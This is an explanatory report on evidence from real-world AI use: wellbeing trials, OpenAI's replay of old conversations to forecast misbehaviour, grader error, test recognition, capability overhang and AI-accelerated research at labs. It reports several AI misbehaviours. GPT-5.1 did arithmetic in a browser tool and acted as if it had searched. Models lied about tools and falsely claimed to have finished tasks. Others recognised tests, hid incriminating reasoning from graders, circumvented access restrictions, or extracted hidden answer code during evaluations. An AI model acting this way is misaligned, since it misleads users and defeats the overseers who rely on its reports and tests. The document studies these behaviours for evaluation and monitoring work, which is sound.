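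In one study, people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so this doesn't prove that longer use caused harm. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so socialising less may have led to at least some of the longer use.

The randomized comparisons found only small differences. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, and people who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. The voice result is less certain than it looks because people using the engaging voice talked for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations make people lonelier, comparing people who spent equal time misses part of the harm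 from voice.

The trial also had no group without AI. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a comparison with people not using AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce it. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group (p = 0.028), and reported seeing more people in person. Their mood and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly.

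About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so replacing friends with a chatbot probably doesn't explain the difference in loneliness. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use can displace human contact, but the effect is small and was self-reported by people who knew which group they were in. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later, but only 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

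A developer also needs to know which features of a chatbot to change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model to make it friendlier or more distant by set amounts. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks. The friendlier versions increased attachment but didn't improve emotional or social health. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a more distant one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

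In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that relies on first impressions will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o.

### Limits and better designs

People's reluctance to give up AI also affects trials other than METR's. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, which would have excluded many of the users most attached to AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Assigning whole developers would stop them from holding back particular tasks from the trial, but would probably make more of them refuse to join.

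A staggered rollout avoids much of this difficulty because everyone eventually gets the tool. A company with 40 teams could give an agent to ten of them each month, in random order. In the second month, 20 teams would have it and 20 would not, so researchers could compare them under the same deadlines and market conditions. The comparison group disappears once the last teams get access, so the design is poor for studying slow effects such as loss of skill.

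Some studies use natural experiments, in which an unplanned event creates the comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) lists Italy's ban on ChatGPT as an example, but notes that these studies and the randomised field trials compare AI with no AI. A developer about to replace one model with another needs to compare the two models. It could randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, so nobody would have to work without AI. However, Phang and colleagues argue that experiments on users' emotional wellbeing should include only people who have opted in.

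Trials can also miss effects on people who don't use the AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while bugs and the time spent reviewing code grew several times faster. If an agent saves each user two hours a week but adds an hour of review for a colleague in the comparison group, the trial will show a benefit of three hours, though each pair has gained only one. Assigning whole teams or hospitals at random keeps most of these effects inside the group that caused them, but requires many more people.

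Rare harms are even harder to measure. Nearly 106,000 women took part in the Swedish trial, but researchers couldn't tell from it whether interval cancers had fallen. To study much rarer harms, such as mental health crises triggered by a chatbot, researchers have to rely on incident reports and much larger samples of conversations.

Results also go out of date. The Swedish trial published its main result three years after the last woman joined, and METR's first trial used models that developers had largely replaced by the time of its second. Repeating a trial with the same methods and some of the same people, as METR tried to do, at least shows which way the effect is moving. Between trials, hospitals can run new software on old scans, which takes far less time than recruiting another 100,000 women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version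 used in Sweden with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This method can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

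## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Hospitals can run new screening software on old mammograms, and OpenAI does something similar with old conversations. Before releasing a model, it takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and has already used it to inform release decisions. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

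1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model answers the message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions and measure how many answers show each behaviour. These misbehaviour rates are the forecast.
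5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The method regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how users would have reacted to the new model or where the conversation would have gone. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or encouraging someone's delusions. The other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

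The sample excluded business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results therefore provide little evidence about business use and coding agents, where models have the most freedom.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways to forecast. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

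In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. This gap slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where the test found no failures in any model and so gave no direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Still, a test that can't detect a change is a poor warning system, and the simulation didn't need a separate set of prompts for each behaviour.

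The forecasts of exact rates are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

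In the formal comparison, the simulation did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and for only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

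A developer would care more about whether to believe a forecast of a large change. For eight behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the rate measured for GPT-5.2 by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of the eight moved in the forecast direction. The best example was lying about tools, which the simulation predicted would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 207. The other three, harassment, fabricating facts and a habit called calculator hacking, were forecast to become rarer but became more common. It is probably safer to compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, as Williams and colleagues did when they scored direction, because a constant error in the replay then affects both.

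The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The March forecasts did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13), but the April forecasts did (p = 0.006). The team then found a mistake in how it had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it weakened the result to p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues report all three figures and say that nobody should treat the last one as confirmation. The simulation probably forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts, but one release and nine comparable behaviours are too few to be sure.

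### Calculator hacking

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the model had learned to do arithmetic in its web browser tool and behave as though it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its designers wanted. The team knows of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT across the four releases.

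Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and calculator hacking was easier to find because it was the most common misbehaviour in OpenAI's data. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. However, if the audit can't detect some type of failure, it will miss that failure both before and after release, and the forecast will seem complete.

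By GPT-5.2, calculator hacking had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 answers. The simulation forecast that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, at 1.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. On a service that sends 10 million such answers a day, that would mean 3,520 cases a day instead of the 170 forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would also have given too low a forecast, but only by a factor of about 3.

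To find the cause of errors like this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rate in GPT-5.4's own replay) × (rate in GPT-5.4's own replay ÷ actual rate)

The first ratio has the same model and replay software in both halves, so it measures only the change in what people were asking. The second ratio uses the same model and kind of conversations, so it measures any difference between the replay and the real product. For calculator hacking, most of the error seems to have come from the replay. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

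Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking needs a browser tool, so even a small difference in how the replay handled that tool might have suppressed it. Developers can check for this kind of problem before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations. If a behaviour common in real use hardly appears in the replay, they shouldn't trust a forecast that the next model will rarely do it. A close match is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two kinds of error can cancel out.

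### Whether the model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations should give a model fewer clues that someone is testing it. To check this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it.

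| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

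The 26.8% figure for scheming tests comes mainly from one test that gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those 6,000. In several of the other tests, the model never mentioned being tested. Designers of alignment tests can therefore avoid the most obvious clues, although GPT-5.2 still recognised nearly all of these tests when asked directly.

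This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2, but the experiment was easier than an actual forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the earlier answers come from another model, and a capable new model may detect that they don't sound like its own. Repeating the measurements with a new model on an older model's conversations would show whether that happens.

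Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested is becoming a bigger problem for ordinary tests. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found higher evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Apollo did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

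### Replaying an agent's work

A chatbot can often answer from the conversation alone, but an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Recreating all of them is often impractical. Running an unreleased model on live systems is worse, because the model could leak data or delete something during the test.

Williams and colleagues got around this by having GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. When the agent asks to fetch a web page, for example, the imitator writes what the page would probably have returned. They tried this on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. The imitator could consult:

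- the original session, so that an identical request got an identical result, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only versions of network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then judged which of two endings, one real and one simulated, was the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

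The result is impressive, but the same model was both imitator and judge. If GPT-5.4 tends to overlook some flaw in its own imitations, it would also miss that flaw as the judge, while GPT-5.5 might notice it. A better check was to have GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions, which produced rates of misbehaviour roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

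The original session also helps less when the new model takes very different steps to complete the task. A much more capable model will probably do this more often, so the imitation is likely to be least realistic for the models that developers most need to test.

### How many conversations a forecast needs

Rare failures are hard to forecast even with a perfect replay. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of thumb that a test with no failures in n conversations puts a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

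If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it, and the developer would need to simulate 30 million for a 95% chance. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would still happen nearly 50 times a day.

Telling whether a failure has become more common takes far more data than finding it. If the old and new rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed for each model is roughly:

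n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rates per 100,000 conversations | Conversations needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 100 and 150 | 78,400 |
| 10 and 20 | 235,000 |
| 10 and 15 | 784,000 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 7.84 million |

Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for each of the earlier models. With 200,000 per model, the chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000 conversations is only about 29%. Many of the kinds of prohibited content they tracked had rates in that range, so some of the changes they used to score the forecasts may be due to random variation. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so developers need even larger samples if a few people account for many of the failures.

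Developers can estimate the rates of rare failures better by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which Williams and colleagues propose as a future improvement. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves an agent that can make payments, and a dangerous failure happens in 1 in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall rate is 1 in 10 million. Simulating 100,000 payment conversations would produce about ten failures, and the developer could multiply the observed rate by 1/1,000 to estimate the overall rate. But this works only if the developer already knows where the failures are concentrated, and it can't help with failures that depend on a tool no earlier model had.

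### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the grader is always right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a paper on using language models as graders, gives the standard formula for a grader that makes mistakes. The formula uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it passes.

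flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 answers, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks 1 million of them. The grader catches 90 of the 100 real failures, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, or about 1,000 in total, so only about 8% of the flagged answers are real failures. If the next model misbehaved twice as often, the number of flags would rise by only about 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180.

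The formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, together with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. With the numbers above, the correction recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. But if the developer believed the specificity was 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Measuring specificity that precisely would require checking nearly 400,000 harmless answers by hand. For rare failures, having people read the 1,090 flagged answers and discard the false alarms is far more practical.

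To estimate what a grader misses, people have to read some of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for agents that carry out transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. With a grader like that, a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true failure rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another difficulty, which arises when comparing two models. A developer may measure the grader's accuracy once and apply the same correction to both models, even though the grader makes different mistakes on each. Suppose a new model's writing style raises the grader's false alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The new model would then seem to misbehave in 20 more answers per 100,000, even if only its style had changed.

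OpenAI's study used the same graders to score the simulated and real conversations. This is the right way to check the replay, because the graders' mistakes should be similar in both. But because of those shared mistakes, a forecast can match the observed rate perfectly while both are wrong. The study tested how well OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, which is the same as predicting misbehaviour only if the graders are accurate.

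### Using public conversations instead

Only developers hold recent private conversations, so OpenAI also tested whether outsiders could use public ones. WildChat contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write a new final answer for 100,000 of these conversations.

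Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy can help researchers choose what to investigate, but it is too low to determine whether a particular model has improved.

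*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though nobody had seen this behavior in 2023. An outside researcher with access to the model could therefore have found it without private data.

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related behaviours than for the others. They put six categories in the agent-related group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight are agent-related. The gap was statistically significant, but its size is doubtful. An obvious reason for the gap is that about two thirds of the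 WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. Such comparisons are rarely possible with private data because companies can't share their users' conversations with competitors. GPT-5.4 flagged anything it considered misaligned in the models' answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios to test alignment, the two rankings matched almost exactly (rank correlation 0.97).

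Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the two methods may agree because both mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or handles refusals badly. The agreement might instead mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high, but this seems less likely given how short and ordinary the WildChat conversations are. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Switching to the company's older o3 model barely changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

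### Dependence on visible reasoning

When checking for misalignment, OpenAI's graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and the definitions of some categories depend on that reasoning. For example, an answer counts as fabricating facts only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would therefore get a better score without becoming more honest.

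Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat test without it. The average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but for concealing uncertainty it roughly tripled. Graders can often spot an unfinished task from the answer and the tool calls, but they can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts if they don't know it had any.

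The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This could distort forecasts like OpenAI's latest published simulation, in which the company replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But the graders judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and the card also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so the drop may partly reflect misbehaviour the graders missed.

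Some of the 53% could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. If, hypothetically, graders caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. In a test that OpenAI built after training Astra, the models ran into a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. However, Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI could get a clearer answer by regrading the same 54,000 replayed tasks from the agents' actions alone and checking whether the gap between the models remains.

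## What evidence from use says about coming capabilities

A replay takes today's requests as given, so it can't show what people will ask for once a model can do more. Forecasting those requests requires separating four things that can change at different times: what a model can do, what people let it do, how widely they use it, and what harm or benefit follows. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year to February 2026, the length of programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. A model is equally capable in every country, but over half the population used AI in some countries, while probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

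| What changes | Evidence that tracks it | What the evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Tests; well-documented successes in use | That an ability is missing, if nobody has tried hard to use it |
| What people let it do | Approval settings, turn lengths, the tools people connect | Whether the model could have handled more |
| How widely people use it | User counts, downloads, surveys | What they use it for, or how well it works |
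| What harm or benefit follows | Trials, incident reports | Whether better models, more trust or more users caused the change |

A change in one row is weak evidence of a change in another. For example, action tools' growing share of downloads shows that developers wanted agents to do more, but models may not have become any better at doing it.

### The gap between ability and trust

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy used the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy users give them. The study compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours with the length of turns in Claude Code, where only 1 in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A large overhang would matter for safety because, if users came to trust their agents over a few months, much riskier uses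 could spread without a new model release to evaluate.

The two numbers both come in units of time, but they measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and not how long an agent can work alone. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in its collection, has the agent attempt each one six times, and fits a curve:

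chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, and few people would leave it to work unsupervised at those odds. If β were 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a human 75 minutes or less.

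Speed affects the comparison even more. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, almost exactly as long as Claude Code's longest turns. For the most ambitious users, at least, the apparent sevenfold gap could come entirely from measuring tasks in human time and turns in agent time. Turn length also makes users look less trusting than they are when an agent stops to ask a question, because this splits a long job into two turns. Anthropic warned that the figures weren't directly comparable.

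METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole. A fixed set of tasks can still show that one model is better than another, even if the hours attached to the tasks are wrong. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* therefore goes too far in arguing that unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers mean the benchmark provides almost no evidence about wider automation. But the criticism does apply to the overhang calculation, which depends on the hours themselves.

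METR's estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete, measured in the hours a person would need, have become less reliable as models improve. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The range is wide partly because long tasks are scarce. The collection that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

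Cheating made the next estimate even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. By 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. It is clear enough from METR's latest assessment that these abilities are growing, but there is no longer a reliable estimate in hours to compare with the length of a session.

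Users have meanwhile become more willing to let models work alone. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that one early tester left the model working overnight on six codebases, and it kept going for over 18 hours. This is one satisfied customer's account, so it can't show how common such sessions are. A company could measure the overhang, the gap between what a model can do alone and what users let it do, by sampling sessions at random, estimating how long each job would have taken a person, and checking how often users step in on jobs that the same model completes alone in tests.

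### From a test network to real attacks

Cyber security allows a rough comparison between when models show a capability in tests and when attackers use it, because the UK AI Security Institute tests what models can do to a network and the country's National Cyber Security Centre monitors what attackers do. The test results below come from the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), and the centre's findings from CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026).

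| Date in 2026 | Tests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyber operations |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network | |
| September to November | | The centre sees "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents |
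| December | The institute reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest network in every completed run | |

The rise in attacks began about five months after the first success on a test network. We'd expect a lag like this, because attackers need time to get hold of a capable model, build tools around it and find victims, and because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Even in the December result, the models faced no active defenders, ran with their safeguards off and had extra starting access because of a setup error.

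But the order of events doesn't show that the ability measured in April caused the attacks in September. The attackers the centre described had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, and nothing ties them to Claude Mythos Preview. The centre also said the attacks weren't novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Such attacks may have depended more on lower prices and better software than on a new ability. AI was already helping attackers before April, and security staff may have looked harder for signs of it after the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

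The length of the lag depends on which dates are used to measure it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the ability reported in December had existed for at least two months. Measuring from one publication to the next would give the wrong interval and might even reverse the order of events. A sounder method would be to identify the models the attackers used and run them on the April network. If the models could already beat it a year earlier, the delay came from criminals' tools and habits. If they had only recently become able to do so, the case for a link with capability would be much stronger.

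### AI companies as early adopters

Staff at AI companies can use new models before customers can, and they know better than most people how to use them well, so what they delegate today may be an early sign of what others will delegate later. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic describes its staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then letting agents edit whole files, and by 2026 using agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The use of AI in AI research also matters because if it speeds up that research, every other capability forecast here will arrive sooner.

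METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking for that speedup. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

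The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't judge much of this for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

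Anthropic's other measures show a much larger contribution from AI. The company said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. Staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

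METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, and it had reasons from before. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such gains. Even an accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast, because AI doesn't speed up everything. If a share s of the work goes k times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

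overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If half the work goes 12 times faster, the overall speedup is only 1.85, and it would be only 2 if that half took no time at all. A commenter on Kwa's estimate of research productivity made the related point that programmers may now test many more ideas than before while finding good ones about as often. A 45-fold increase in code alongside a doubling of progress suggests that something like this is happening at Anthropic, and that the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed.

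Google DeepMind's experience was similar. AI wrote most of its production code, but in October the company reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually strong score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

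These two statements are hard to reconcile, but they don't contradict each other. AI might be contributing a great deal while other sources of progress decline, which would leave the overall pace steady. Gains after October might also explain the difference, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken imprecisely. A measured index deserves more weight than an interview remark, though the same company produced both.

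The Anthropic case is most instructive for monitoring because of its timing. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the company exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still said that internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Six weeks later METR published its estimate of about twice the earlier pace.

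Anthropic's wording may have been literally true. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7. But "about 2" would have been more useful to a reader who wanted early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

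Outsiders who tracked only released models would have had trouble seeing the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that explanation untenable. AI companies' use of their own models is therefore probably the earliest signal discussed here, but also the hardest for outsiders to check.

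### Choosing the signs in advance

Two methods try to identify warning signs in advance. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes one, in which experts identify the milestones that would have to come before some large change, such as AI that matches people at most tasks. The experts then draw a diagram with arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good "canary", or early warning sign, because reaching it would bring many other advances closer.

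The diagram makes experts state their assumptions, so others can dispute a particular arrow rather than a predicted date. It still depends on the experts identifying the right route. An AI system might reach the same end without passing a milestone they thought essential, in which case the canary would give no warning.

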